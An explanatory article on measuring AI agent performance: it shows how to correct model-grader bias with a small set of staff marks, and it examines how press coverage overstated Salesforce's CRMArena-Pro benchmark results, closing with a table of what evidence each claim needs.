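Firms usually have plenty of real requests, and the expensive part is marking the answers. A model grader can stretch a small set of human marks. Let the grader mark *N* real tasks, and let staff and the grader both mark another *n*. The corrected estimate is

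$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - \hat{y}_j),$$

where *ŷ* is the grader's mark and *y* the staff's. The second term removes the grader's average bias. Suppose the marks are pass or fail, *N* is 2,000 and *n* is 100. If the grader disagrees with staff on 10% of tasks, equally often in each direction, the margin shrinks from 9.8 points to 6.6. If it disagrees on 30%, the margin grows to 11, and the firm would do better to ignore the grader. van Elburg and colleagues describe an earlier tool for testing retrieval systems, ARES, that calibrates its model graders in a similar spirit, with 150 human judgements per subject area.

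### Which claims need real tasks

The best-known result from CRMArena-Pro is that the leading agent completed about 35% of tasks in conversation. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported this as the success rate of "leading artificial intelligence agents", which a reader could easily take to mean that AI agents fail 65% of business tasks. The title of The Decoder's article, *Salesforce's CRM benchmark finds AI agents struggle in real-world business scenarios*, presents the result as a real-world finding, though the article mentions that the data is synthetic. TechRadar's *Surprisingly enough, it seems some AI agents aren't quite up to scratch* also mentions the synthetic data.

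The 65% is the failure rate of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at one fictional company. The nine models had an average failure rate of 75% in those conversations. Gemini's 35% success rate is an average over four groups of skills with equal weight. The model scored 54.5% on following set workflows, 38.3% on database questions, 27.0% on checking policies and 20.7% on searching and interpreting text. At a firm where 70% of requests were workflows and the rest were evenly split, the same scores would average 47%. If 70% involved searching and interpreting text instead, they would average 26%.

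PPC Land also attributes 45% of failures to agents that didn't gather enough information. That figure comes from nine of the 20 failed conversations that Huang and colleagues read, with a 95% interval of 23% to 68%.

Salesforce concludes that without a robust platform, generic agents are "simply not enterprise-ready". Salesforce sells such a platform, and Huang and colleagues didn't test an agent built on one, so the benchmark can't show that a platform would close the gap.

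| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored GPT-4o on CRMArena-Pro | The synthetic scores alone |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro would beat GPT-4o at a particular firm | About 100 of the firm's own tasks, if the gap is near 15 points |
| An agent will complete 35% of a firm's requests | The firm's own tasks, with a margin of 10 points for 100 of them |
| AI agents fail 65% of business tasks | Real tasks from many firms, in proportion to how often they come up |
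| Generic agents aren't ready for business use | Real tasks, attempted by the agents, by the staff who do the work now and by the product offered instead |
| An agent doesn't leak confidential information | Thousands of real requests |
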